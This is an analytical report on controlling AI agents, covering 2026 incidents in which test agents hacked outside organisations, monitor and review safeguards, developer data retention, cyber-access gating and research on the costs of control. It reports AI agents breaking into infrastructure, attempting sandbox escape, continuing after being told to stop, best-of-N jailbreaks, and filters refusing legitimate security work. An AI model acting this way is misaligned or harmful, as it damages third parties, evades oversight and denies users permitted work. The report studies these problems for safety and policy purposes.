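These rates don't apply to customers' agents, because the developers asked the models to hack and switched off some safeguards. OpenAI's test agents also ran without the instructions and Auto-review system used in its products. An employee who asks Codex to fix a sales report isn't asking it to hack, and has more protections in place.

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that their product safeguards would have changed the outcome. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the Codex harness and instructions could cut agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. When OpenAI applied Auto-review to records from the incident, the tool flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic says the safeguards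 on its released models would have blocked what its test models did, but its account includes no test of this.

The hundredfold reduction comes from an experiment, so it is stronger evidence than the other claims. But how much it lowers the overall risk depends on how many attempts the agents make. If a safeguard lowered the chance of success from 0.5% to 0.005% per attempt, the risk over 200 attempts would fall from 63% to 1%, but over 20,000 attempts it would still reach 63% with the safeguard in place.

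The claims about Auto-review and the monitor are weaker because they are based on a replay of known events. A blocked agent might have tried something else, and the staff who received an earlier alert let the test continue. OpenAI has since tightened its rules for responding to such alerts.

### "Tens of thousands" of incidents

In November 2026, ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reported, without naming a source for the figure, that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating "tens of thousands of security breaches". The same number had appeared in September in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on unnamed sources, but there it referred to incidents, meaning steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included failed attempts and tests in which a company was trying to make its model misbehave, and most incidents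 had caused no known harm.

A total that large is plausible if incidents are defined this broadly. Mills reports that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. Those tests were extreme because the model could not complete the task without escaping. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempted escapes.

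The companies themselves have reported far fewer outside organisations. Anthropic's July review found three. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). A notification doesn't necessarily mean a break-in. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* says some cases involved models using internet access in unintended ways.

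OpenAI's count may still rise. Mint reports that the company is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expects this to take months. Inc. Russia reports that a lawsuit California filed on 16 November cites at least 80 incidents, and that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety. Neither company has confirmed anywhere near "tens of thousands of breaches" in these statements, though neither company's review rules out more.

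### Measured and inferred gains

The best-measured gains come from experiments that add one control and keep everything else the same. Two examples are Jing's sandbox comparison and the test in which Caper's reviewer judged the same tasks with and without a report of what each command had done. Both used the researchers' own benchmarks, so they are better evidence that the controls helped than of how much they would help the retailer.

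Some limits on the size of the harm need checking more than measuring. If the database account has no access to customer details, an agent can't extract them through that account, however many times it tries. The retailer can verify this by trying to read the details from that account. It still has to look for other accounts and shared services that lead to the same data, because the case of OpenAI's agents, which had no direct internet access, shows that blocking the direct route may not be enough.

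We can still only infer how well a full set of product controls protects against a persistent agent. Multiplying the published miss rates would assume that the layers fail independently, and the 2026 incidents show how wrong that assumption can be. A better test would turn on every layer, let agents try repeatedly and share what they learn, and record which layer stopped each attempt. Repeating the test with a different layer switched off each time would show how much each adds to the rest.

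Such a test can also expose faults that design review misses. Jing's benchmark uncovered four defects that design review had not found. One of them had made the system stricter than intended, so it did not show up in the overall security figures.

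## When control raises or lowers willingness to cooperate

Controls on an AI agent also affect the people and organisations around it. If employees object to monitoring, some may switch to an agent that nobody monitors. A developer that fears its auditor may stop looking for problems that the auditor would not find on its own. Either reaction would reduce the protection that the controls provide.

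Economists and organisation researchers have for decades studied how people react to control, mostly among workers and trading companies. They have found that control can make people contribute less, but can also help parties who would otherwise avoid each other to cooperate. Economists call the party who wants something done the principal and the party who does it the agent, though "worker" is clearer than "agent" when AI agents are also being discussed.

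### The hidden-costs experiment

Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired people in a simple game. The worker starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The worker chooses a number of points, *x*, to give up, and the principal receives double that number:

worker's payoff = 120 − *x*

principal's payoff = 2*x*

Before the worker chose how much to give, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the choice free. Each worker answered for both cases before learning which one applied, so the researchers could compare each person's two answers. Workers who cared only about money would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so imposing a minimum would always benefit the principal.

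| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when free | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Imposing a minimum of 5 or 10 cost the principal money, and only the minimum of 20 paid off. The reason is that a minimum has opposite effects on different people. Suppose a share *p* of workers give nothing unless forced, and the rest give *g* when free and *h* under a minimum of *m*. Then control benefits the principal only if

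*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × (*g* − *h*)

If the generous workers cut their contribution from 30 to 15 in response to a minimum of 10, the minimum raises the average contribution only when more than 60% of workers are selfish. If a minimum of 20 makes the generous workers give 20, it raises the average when more than a third are selfish. A weak control can therefore lead to lower contributions than either a strong control or no control.

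Most of the workers who reacted negatively said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. Another version of the game supports the distrust explanation. Workers gave considerably more when the experimenters set the minimum of 10 than when the principal chose to impose it.

### Repetitions, and conditions that weaken the effect

*Hidden costs of control* by Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2025, first version 2012) reports the main attempt to repeat the experiment. They tested the two lower minimums with four groups of students, 476 people in all. Hidden costs appeared again, but they usually weren't large enough to outweigh the benefit of the minimum. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed".

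In an extension, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues paid everyone a flat fee regardless of their choices, and the hidden costs of control then exceeded the benefits. Generosity cost workers no money in that version, so they may have had more of it to withdraw. This result is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how they would respond to control. A user who says monitoring would drive them away may stay if the monitored agent is the best one for the job.

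The size of the effect also seems to vary between groups of people. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) compared reactions to control in the two parts of Germany. They describe laboratory evidence from different countries as mixed on whether the loss of motivation is substantial.

The effect of control also depends on how the principal imposes it. In one later experiment, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both parties. In another, it was smaller when the control did not single out one worker, or when it protected something the principal already owned. Kessler and Leider (2012), in *Norms and Contracting*, let people make simple contracts before playing one of four games. The most effective contract always included an unenforceable "handshake" agreement to take the action that was best for both sides together. They argue that contracts set the norms of a relationship and that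 people dislike breaking those norms.

Control can reduce effort more when people share a history. Wiederhold and Riener (2016) had some pairs play a coordination game together first, and the workers in these pairs reduced their effort more under control than workers without that experience. They suggest that the two groups may have differed in how much control they considered excessive. The economist Bruno Frey had similarly predicted that strict monitoring would backfire less on remote employees because their relationship with the employer is less personal. If so, a user who has never dealt with anyone at the developer may react less strongly than an employee whose own manager starts reading their sessions.

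### Control in paid work

Economists used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to test whether control reduces cooperation outside the laboratory. They hired 693 workers in the United States to extract information from pictures of lacrosse matches, without telling them it was an experiment. Everyone first did 20 pictures for a fixed payment of one dollar. For the next 20, some workers were told they would not be paid if they marked more than eight pictures as unreadable. A lazy worker could easily get round this rule by entering false information. The economists made the rule easy to evade so that better discipline would not mask any harm from control.

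The rule reduced the average worker's output by 5.5%. The more motivated workers, those who had spent more time on the first set, reduced their output by 8.7%, while the others did not reduce theirs. Workers did 20.5% worse on the hardest third of the pictures and about the same on the easiest third.

Monitoring has produced better results when people can't easily get around it. Nagin and colleagues found in 2002 that most workers performed worse when their employer monitored them less. Belot and Schröder (2016) studied a job with several parts and found that monitoring improved the part the employer checked but worsened the rest. An employer who measures only the checked part would overestimate the benefit. The retailer could make this mistake if it monitored only how employees answer approval prompts and they became less careful when reading the agent's code.

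### Contracts and goodwill

Frey's explanation of such losses is known as crowding out. Some people work well because they enjoy the task or feel loyal to the employer, and control can weaken that motivation so that they only try to meet the minimum. This could happen even if nobody feels insulted. For example, a worker who is told how many pictures they can skip may start treating that rule as the whole job.

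Malhotra and Murnighan (2002) applied a similar argument to contracts, focusing on how each party explains the other's good behaviour. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* illustrates it with two competitors that agree not to use a cheap but polluting process. If they rely on each other's word and both keep it, their chief executives come to trust one another, but if they sign a formal contract, each assumes that only the contract stops the other from using the process. Even a contract that works can therefore prevent the companies from learning whether they could trust each other without it.

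Malhotra and Lumineau (2011), in *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict*, separate a contract's control provisions, which guard against cheating, from its coordination provisions, which settle who does what and how the parties will communicate. They also separate goodwill trust, a belief in the other side's good intentions, from competence trust, a belief in its ability. They coded the contracts and the companies' letters and other messages to each other in 102 disputes between buyers and suppliers, using more than 150,000 pages from a law firm's files.

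In Malhotra and Lumineau's study, contracts with more control provisions were associated with higher competence trust but lower goodwill trust, and overall the companies were less likely to keep working together. Coordination provisions were associated with higher competence trust and a greater likelihood of continuing. Malhotra and Lumineau do not report a gain in goodwill trust from coordination provisions, though they had expected one.

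These companies were in disputes serious enough to involve lawyers, so the sample leaves out contracts that prevented such disputes. Companies that distrusted each other from the start may also have asked for more control provisions, so distrust could be a cause of the provisions as well as an effect.

Research on contracts that had not ended in a dispute is more favourable. According to WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger questioned the common assumption that contracts undermine trust, and their data suggested the opposite. A contract can clarify roles and let each side see the other keep its promises. *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* (Lumineau, 2017) notes that companies often use contracts and informal relationships together, and that researchers still disagree about how contracts and trust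 affect each other.

### Control between parties with no shared history

A company entering a new alliance can't yet judge its partner's goodwill. Das and Teng (1998), in *Between trust and control*, argue that it needs confidence that the partner will cooperate. Trust and control both add to this confidence, so a company with little trust in a partner can still go ahead if it has enough control. They accept that control mechanisms can also change the level of trust.

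Das and Teng (2001) argue that goodwill trust and rules about behaviour reduce the risk that a partner will act in bad faith, while competence trust and checks on results reduce the risk that an honest partner will fail. Shared norms reduce both risks. In *Trust, Control, and Risk* (2007), Şengün and Nazli Wasti tested this framework on a long-term supply agreement in the pharmaceutical industry and found support for all but three of its propositions.

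A recent experiment suggests that control is not enough when trust is very low. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026) varied both the initial trust between trading partners and their tools for enforcing agreements. Better enforcement greatly increased the gains from trade when trust was high, and more trust did so only when the enforcement tools were good. Bartling and colleagues argue that, under the same rules, both sides may cooperate or neither may, depending on what they expect of each other, and that initial trust determines which pattern they settle into. If this holds outside the laboratory, a deployer that already suspects a developer of misusing its data may gain little confidence from an additional audit right.

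### O'Neill on accountability

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that targets, audits and published records could damage the trust they were meant to restore. British governments had demanded more of them in response to a supposed loss of trust in hospitals, schools and other public bodies. Regulators tend to choose indicators that are easy to measure. Professionals then work towards those indicators, sometimes at the expense of patients or pupils, and end up answering more to the regulator than to the public.

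O'Neill was also sceptical of transparency, because publishing more information does not stop people from deceiving, and people who know that everything they write will become public may write less frankly. She wanted what she called "intelligent accountability", in which professionals keep some room to govern themselves and independent people with enough time and expertise judge their work. Her aim was for people to trust those who deserve it, rather than to raise the overall level of trust.

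Her lectures argue from examples and do not measure how often accountability backfires. Belot and Schröder's result fits her argument about indicators. Her argument about frankness is harder to test, because a researcher would need to know what people left out.

### How far the results carry over

The workers in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment were anonymous, played for small sums and could respond to control only by giving less. A company under audit can challenge the auditor, hide evidence, hire a better compliance team or move its work elsewhere. The control in the experiment was a minimum contribution, which removed some of the workers' choices, whereas an audit or a session monitor records choices without removing any.

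People within a company may also react differently to the same audit. Engineers may resent it, while lawyers welcome the protection and sales staff show the certificate to customers. Commercial contracts are closer to the regulation of AI developers than student games are, but both companies agree to a contract, while a regulator can impose duties on a company without its consent. If the finding about singling people out holds for companies, a law that applies to every developer should seem less like a personal accusation than a demand aimed at one of them. None of these studies tests that finding on companies or examines how states respond to each other's controls.

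The experiments are therefore useful mainly for identifying which features of a control might cause a bad reaction. Neither the 5.5% loss among picture workers nor any figure from the laboratory games is a sound estimate for AI companies or their customers.

### Restrictions on software and on people

All these studies concern controls on people or companies. A permission rule that keeps the retailer's agent out of the customer table restricts software, and doesn't necessarily imply that the employee using the agent is dishonest. But the workers in Kosfeld and Falk's study objected to losing choices as well as to being distrusted, and restricting an agent can also take choices away from its user. If a sandbox keeps blocking the test of the sales report, the employee may be annoyed without feeling accused.

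Monitoring an employee's sessions with an agent is more likely to signal distrust, because a monitor meant to catch the agent's errors also records the employee's half-formed ideas and mistakes. The employee may accept an automated check for data leaks but object if a manager can read the same record before a pay review. Restrictions that depend on who the user is, such as reserving advanced security tools for verified accounts, also involve a judgement about the person.

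### Predictions for users, developers and regulators

The explanations lead to different predictions about a user whose sessions are monitored, a developer under audit, and a regulator to whom a developer offers information that the law doesn't require.

| Explanation | Monitored user | Audited developer | Regulator offered voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control signals distrust | Reacts worst to monitoring that targets them personally | Volunteers less if the audit singles it out | Gets fewer offers if it answers each one with suspicion |
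| Control crowds out goodwill | Follows the monitored rules and takes less care elsewhere | Does what the audit requires and drops extra testing | Learns more about a developer's intentions than from a compulsory report |
| Control makes cooperation possible | Gives the agent sensitive work sooner | Wins customers who don't yet know it | Can rely on the information only if it can check some of it |
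| Accountability distorts the work | Avoids legitimate tasks that might look bad in a log | Works towards the audit's indicators | Gets more documents and less frankness |

Some of these predictions can be true at the same time. A new customer may give the retailer's agent more access because monitoring exists, while an experienced employee may resent the same monitoring. Greater willingness to give access should be most common where the parties have no history, and resentment where they already get on well.

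A study could test whether users object out of distrust or annoyance by keeping the restrictions the same and changing who can read the record. If employees object equally whether or not managers have access, distrust of the managers is probably not the main problem. Switching to an unmonitored tool would be stronger evidence of harm than complaints in a survey, given how differently people behaved when money was at stake.

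For developers, crowding out would appear in safety work that the audit doesn't cover. A company might pass every required test while running fewer of its own. An auditor who looked only at the required tests would record an improvement, as the employer in Belot and Schröder's study would have done. Varying some tests from year to year would make this strategy less useful. Coordination provisions, such as an agreed contact for urgent findings, might help the two sides work together without making developers feel more accused.

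Regulators face the hardest trade-off. Voluntary disclosure is evidence that a developer is willing to be open, and making it compulsory removes most of that evidence. But developers can choose to disclose only what makes them look good, so a regulator that cannot check a reassuring report would learn little from it. One compromise is to require reports of serious incidents, check a sample of them, and promise not to punish developers merely for volunteering more. The regulator could then track voluntary reports. If these stop once the requirement takes effect, while incidents keep coming to light in other ways, the requirement has probably made developers less willing to disclose more than they must.

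## User data that developers monitor and capabilities they restrict

Employees may object to managers reading their sessions with an agent, but the agent's developer can often read them too. Developers use this access to look for misuse, and they also restrict which customers can use a model's hacking abilities. Both practices can prevent serious harm, but they mostly affect people who have done nothing wrong.

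### What reaches the developer

When the retailer's agent repairs the sales report, the developer's servers receive the employee's request, the script's text, the error messages, the agent's tool calls and any customer records the agent looks up. The developer does not receive the rest of the customer table or any file the agent never opened, and it cannot see what a script does unless the script's output shows it.

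The harness resends the conversation with every query. If records enter the conversation after the fifth of 40 queries, the developer receives them 35 times, unless the harness shortens the conversation.

Other companies may also receive copies. OpenAI warns companies whose software uses its models through its API that MCP servers belong to third parties with their own retention policies. The retailer therefore has to check the developer's terms and those of every outside tool it connects.

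### Retention periods and human review

OpenAI stores two kinds of API data, abuse monitoring logs and application state. The logs can contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. Application state is the data a feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation, and OpenAI keeps some of it until the customer deletes it.

Google's *Abuse monitoring* covers the Gemini API, while Google Cloud has separate terms for models it sells to businesses. Anthropic applies special rules to its most capable models, listed in its *Covered Models*.

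| Service | What the company keeps to detect misuse | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days by default |
| Anthropic's most capable models | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days by default |
| Google's Gemini API, as of February 2026 | Prompts, added context and outputs | 55 days |
| Other companies' "Advanced AI" models on Google Cloud | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

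OpenAI and Anthropic can keep data longer if the law requires it or for certain safety reasons, such as an investigation. All three companies say they don't train models on business customers' data without permission. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* extends this promise to every model Google manages on that platform.

Automated systems do most of the checking, but people can also review content. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, for example when an automated system has flagged a conversation. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Google lets authorised employees read flagged content from the Gemini API.

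Google Cloud also allows human review for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), but by default exempts customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement. Whether Google's staff may review a customer's use of the model therefore depends partly on the customer's contract, which is a poor guide to how risky that use is.

Consumers have fewer options. Anthropic already keeps the inputs and outputs of people on its Free, Pro and Max plans. Zero-retention contracts have never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) compares talking to an AI with talking to a doctor or a lawyer, and argues that society should protect the privacy of such conversations. He makes exceptions for serious risks, which may go to human review.

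US law requires OpenAI to report apparent images of child sexual abuse to the authorities, so the company keeps flagged images for staff to check, regardless of the retention terms in the customer's contract.

### Zero-retention contracts and their exceptions

Under zero data retention, a developer does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms ask for this because they have promised their clients confidentiality or the law requires it.

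OpenAI's version of zero retention covers only some features of the API and leaves out the service for running agents. A retailer that used this service could have a zero-retention contract and still have session data on OpenAI's servers until the retailer deleted it.

OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, after giving written notice. It then stores that customer's content in encrypted logs, which its staff review only if the law requires it. OpenAI can instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

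Anthropic made a broader exception on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and required 30 days' data retention for both. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for hacking and biology and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that the retention rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that they could avoid it only by using other models.

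Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement in September, after customers objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. In late November, 30-day retention was still the default for all these models, including the newer Fable 5.2. Eligible customers could use Fable models with zero retention, but only in their internal applications and for a limited time, and Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement.

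Cloud providers can prevent a customer from accidentally giving up zero retention. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers, returns an error if an account set to zero retention calls a model that requires retention. If somebody at the retailer switched the nightly job to such a model, the job would fail, but the customer records would not be logged.

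### Misuse spread over many requests

Anthropic keeps data mainly because some attacks only become visible across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until the model stops refusing. A check that processes each request separately and then discards it would register only ordinary refusals, followed by one request that it misjudges.

Retained data also helps developers detect stolen accounts. A thief who uses the retailer's login looks like the retailer, and any single request could be legitimate. A developer can spot the thief by a change from the retailer's usual behaviour, but only with a record of that behaviour. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse has involved credentials stolen from business customers, so retention can protect the customers who object to it.

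OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives similar reasons and adds that an agent may keep acting after its user has told it to stop, which someone can see only by viewing several interactions together.

A developer could detect some of these patterns without storing any text. For instance, counting refusals per account would expose a crude best-of-N attack, but not a group that splits an attack into harmless-looking questions and asks each from a different account.

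The argument for retention is plausible, but neither company's announcement includes a figure for how much more misuse retention catches than checks on single requests. Without that figure, customers can't judge whether 30 days is necessary or a week would catch nearly as much.

Monitoring can conflict with customers' confidentiality obligations even if they trust the developer completely. Anthropic's customers told it that when they add a company to the list of those holding their data, they have to notify their own clients and change contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so even a careful, well-meaning reviewer at Anthropic might not be allowed to read it.

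### What each remedy leaves undetected

Anthropic's June policy relied on retaining user data for a limited time and logging access to it. The retained data gave trained reviewers the evidence they needed to tell an attack from a false alarm. But an attacker who waited more than 30 days between steps could escape detection, unless an earlier step had been flagged. The access log recorded that a reviewer had opened a conversation, but not what the reviewer remembered or repeated afterwards.

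Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September, lets customers store their records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags directly to the customer. The customer's staff investigate, and no review by Anthropic's employees is required. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers, and planned to make it broadly available later in the autumn.

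Sending flags to the customer suits a bank that wants to catch a thief or a dishonest employee. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, because the flag warns them. A busy customer may also ignore its flags, just as OpenAI's own staff failed to act on several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. And if a thief uses accounts stolen from ten companies, each company may see only one weak signal. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement whether its systems combine signals from different customers.

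OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also lets automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions, but it sends OpenAI a signal with the category and severity of any suspected problem and none of the text. OpenAI can therefore restrict a malicious customer's access without that customer's help. However, its staff can't read the evidence, so they may mistake a penetration test (an authorised attack on a company's own systems) for a real attack. The customer can appeal by sharing the relevant records, but doing so may reveal the information the system was supposed to protect.

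Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's scheme with Anthropic's retention rule. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar, though OpenAI's terms still allow retention and human review in severe cases. When OpenAI announced the scheme in August, The Next Web noted that the technical details were not public. OpenAI has since published a white paper, but it is the company's own account of its system.

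Aggregate reporting protects individual users most strongly. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system in which a language model sorts people's data into categories inside secure hardware, and only noisy totals come out. The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the result. For any possible set of results *S*:

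probability of a result in *S* with the person's data ≤ *e*^ε × probability of a result in *S* without it

A smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.1, including one person's data makes any result at most about 11% more likely. The guarantee also protects attackers, because a report that revealed one hacker's account would break it. Developers can therefore use aggregate reports to see how common a kind of use is, but not to identify whom to stop. Google Research applies the system to its Recorder app and cautions that current secure hardware has known weaknesses.

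The retailer could reasonably combine these remedies by keeping its own logs for investigations and letting the developer receive only limited signals. It could also have the agent's database account return invented customer records for testing, so that no real customer's details would reach the developer.

### Identity checks for cyber work

A developer can restrict who has access to a dangerous capability instead of monitoring how everyone uses it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the same hacking skills help people find weaknesses in their own systems and attack somebody else's. A model that refused all such work would be of little use to defenders.

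OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, with access tiers named Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Organisations may have to describe their security work and the tasks they want to do, and OpenAI says approval is not automatic. For individuals, eligibility can depend on their subscription, an identity check and hardware security keys, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. The keys make it harder for a criminal to take over an approved researcher's account.

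Approval covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product. OpenAI requires a separate approval for Daybreak Red. These limits reduce the damage if someone steals an account, but they can also block an approved researcher who opens the wrong project.

Anthropic offers two versions of the same model, Fable for general use and Mythos for approved partners. Google Cloud's "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon has its own abuse monitoring, so customers who want fewer refusals may have to accept closer scrutiny.

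An identity check shows who someone is, but it is little evidence of what they intend. Developers still need to monitor approved users, because an employee of a respected security company could pass the check and then attack a competitor. They also need some way for people without a well-known employer to show that their work is legitimate, since a talented student with no employer might fail the check.

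### Wrongful refusals

Developers acknowledge that their filters sometimes stop legitimate security work. In May 2026, OpenAI said in its documentation that it might send requests to GPT-5.2, an older model, when automated systems mistook them for risky activity. OpenAI also says it may temporarily limit a customer's access while it reviews flagged activity. It expects this to affect only a "small portion of traffic". According to Forrester, Anthropic said that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions fall back to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

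Both figures are shares of overall use, so neither is a false-positive rate for legitimate security work. That rate can be much higher, because security researchers make up a small share of all users. For example, if researchers sent 2% of all requests and the filters stopped 1% of all requests, the filters would block half of the researchers' requests if everything they stopped was legitimate security research.

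Posts on OpenAI's forum describe how refusals affect users. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a self-described security researcher at a large company reports passing the outside identity check, but then being told by OpenAI that it could not verify them or that their account was ineligible. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. The researcher says that Anthropic's equivalent programme verified them immediately. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a previously approved user describes losing access on 19 August, while work was under way, and getting the same message about eligibility.

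These complaints are unverified, and OpenAI may have had reasons it could not share. They don't show how often such refusals happen, but they suggest that an appeal can fail because the person handling it has no power to change the decision. OpenAI could make its programme easier to assess by publishing how many applicants it refuses, how many appeal and how many appeals succeed.

Researchers may also not know when a filter has affected their work. An open refusal lets them apply for access or use another tool, but if a weaker model answers without notice, they may conclude that a program has no flaw when the stronger model would have found one. According to Mentat, an unsigned website, Anthropic silently gave some AI researchers a weaker model at full price, then apologised and reversed the practice within a week. Anthropic had reportedly disclosed the practice in a 319-page document published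 with Fable 5. An anonymous report is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, the disclosure would have helped only the few users who read that far.

### Losing a model that is already in use

Developers can change or withdraw a model after customers have built their work around it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026), an article on the website of the security company JetStream, reports that Anthropic attributed the decision to the US government in its statement. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

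A developer needs some power of this kind because it may discover a serious flaw or receive a government order. But this power creates a risk for the retailer that no permission rule or sandbox can reduce. If the retailer had moved its nightly repairs to Fable 5, it would have had to switch to another model, probably with little notice, and test its controls again, because a different model may attempt different actions.

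Changes to retention terms can have the same effect. In June, a hospital that could not accept 30 days' data retention could keep using older Claude models on its existing terms but could not use the new ones. Longer notice and a guaranteed period of access to the old model would reduce the disruption. Neither would help in an emergency, so a deployer that depends on an agent should keep a second supplier or a way to do the work by hand.

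### What users say about privacy and control

Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that their conversations would stay private. Many discussed personal matters anyway, including health (47.0%), finances (35.3%) and legal questions (12.7%).

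The researchers then gave each participant 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. They randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented. Only consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying information detectably changed participants' views of how appropriate the sharing was. Their views did not detectably differ between a hospital and a technology company as the recipient, or between advertising and fighting terrorism as the purpose.

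If users judge safety monitoring the way the survey's participants judged its scenarios, a developer's good reason for monitoring won't be enough to win them over. Asking for consent and removing names would help more. But none of the scenarios described a developer checking its own logs for misuse, which people might find more acceptable than sharing data with an outsider. Business customers also seem to differ from the participants, since Anthropic's customers cared a great deal about who held their data.

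Participants also said, on average, that they would not give a chatbot access to their email, search history or device, even for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. Many agents need this access. The answers may overstate participants' resistance, because they gave up nothing by saying no and already share more with ChatGPT than their stated concerns would suggest.

In *Autonomy Matters*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people use an agent before asking them about trust. They assigned 450 participants to nine conditions. The agent replied for each participant in a discussion with colleagues or family, using personal information the participant had provided. In different conditions, it asked the participant before every message, never asked, or asked only when a message might contain something sensitive.

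Participants were more concerned, trusted the agent less and were less willing to use it when it used personal information without regard to their privacy preferences. These effects were smaller when the agent asked them only about sensitive messages than when it asked about every message. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking selectively made people feel more in control.

Well-chosen prompts may increase trust by making users feel in control, without actually protecting them. In the older study of agent-written messages, many participants preferred a message that revealed something sensitive, even after reading it. Zhang and colleagues studied what an agent reveals to other people in a conversation, so their results may not apply to what it reveals to its developer.

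### Whose interests an agent serves

A developer can keep a user's data secure and still use its control of the agent against the user. Genasci Smith, Wu and King argue in *Designing Loyalty*, an August 2026 Stanford University brief, that companies may steer agents towards their own interests and that nothing requires them to disclose these conflicts of interest.

The brief's main example is Amazon. Its "Buy for Me" agent, introduced in April 2025, can buy products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026, Amazon combined this with a wider shopping assistant that uses the customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data. The assistant gives shoppers more choice, but it also gives Amazon data on purchases from its competitors. Amazon has a reason to favour its own products and advertisers, and shoppers aren't told how the agent weighs these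 against the alternatives. The brief does not measure whether Amazon steers customers towards them.

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that disclosure would be enough, because users often can't see which options an agent rejected. They propose a legal duty of loyalty, like the duty a lawyer owes a client, for companies whose agents act for consumers in areas such as health and finance. The duty would fall on developers and deployers, since software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. It would have four parts:

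- The companies would disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- They would not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use.
- They would get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

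The rule on data could conflict with misuse monitoring. Keeping a conversation for 30 days to look for hackers does not carry out the user's instructions, so on a strict reading it would need the user's consent, which a hacker could refuse. A law based on the proposal would probably need a narrow exception for security, with limits on retention and access so that companies could not use safety as an excuse to collect data for other purposes.

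Loyalty also can't mean doing whatever the user wants. A developer that blocks a user's attempted break-in protects the intended victim. The brief's proposal allows this because it targets hidden commercial conflicts, but the law would have to define when a refusal is legitimate. Otherwise, a developer could call its agent's refusal to work with a competitor's service a safety measure.

Existing US law offers limited help. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but its early AI cases mostly concerned exaggerated marketing. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would require agent providers to register with the FTC and would ban agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense. The draft's prospects in the Senate were uncertain when the brief appeared.

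Individual lawsuits would not catch much of the steering that agents do toward companies that pay their developers, because users can't see it and each loses only a little. Testing could catch more. An investigator could give an AI travel agent the same request many times, changing only which hotel pays the developer a commission. If the agent recommended a hotel much more often when that hotel paid, the commission would be the likely reason. This test would not require access to the model's internals.

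## What developers show regulators, auditors and each other

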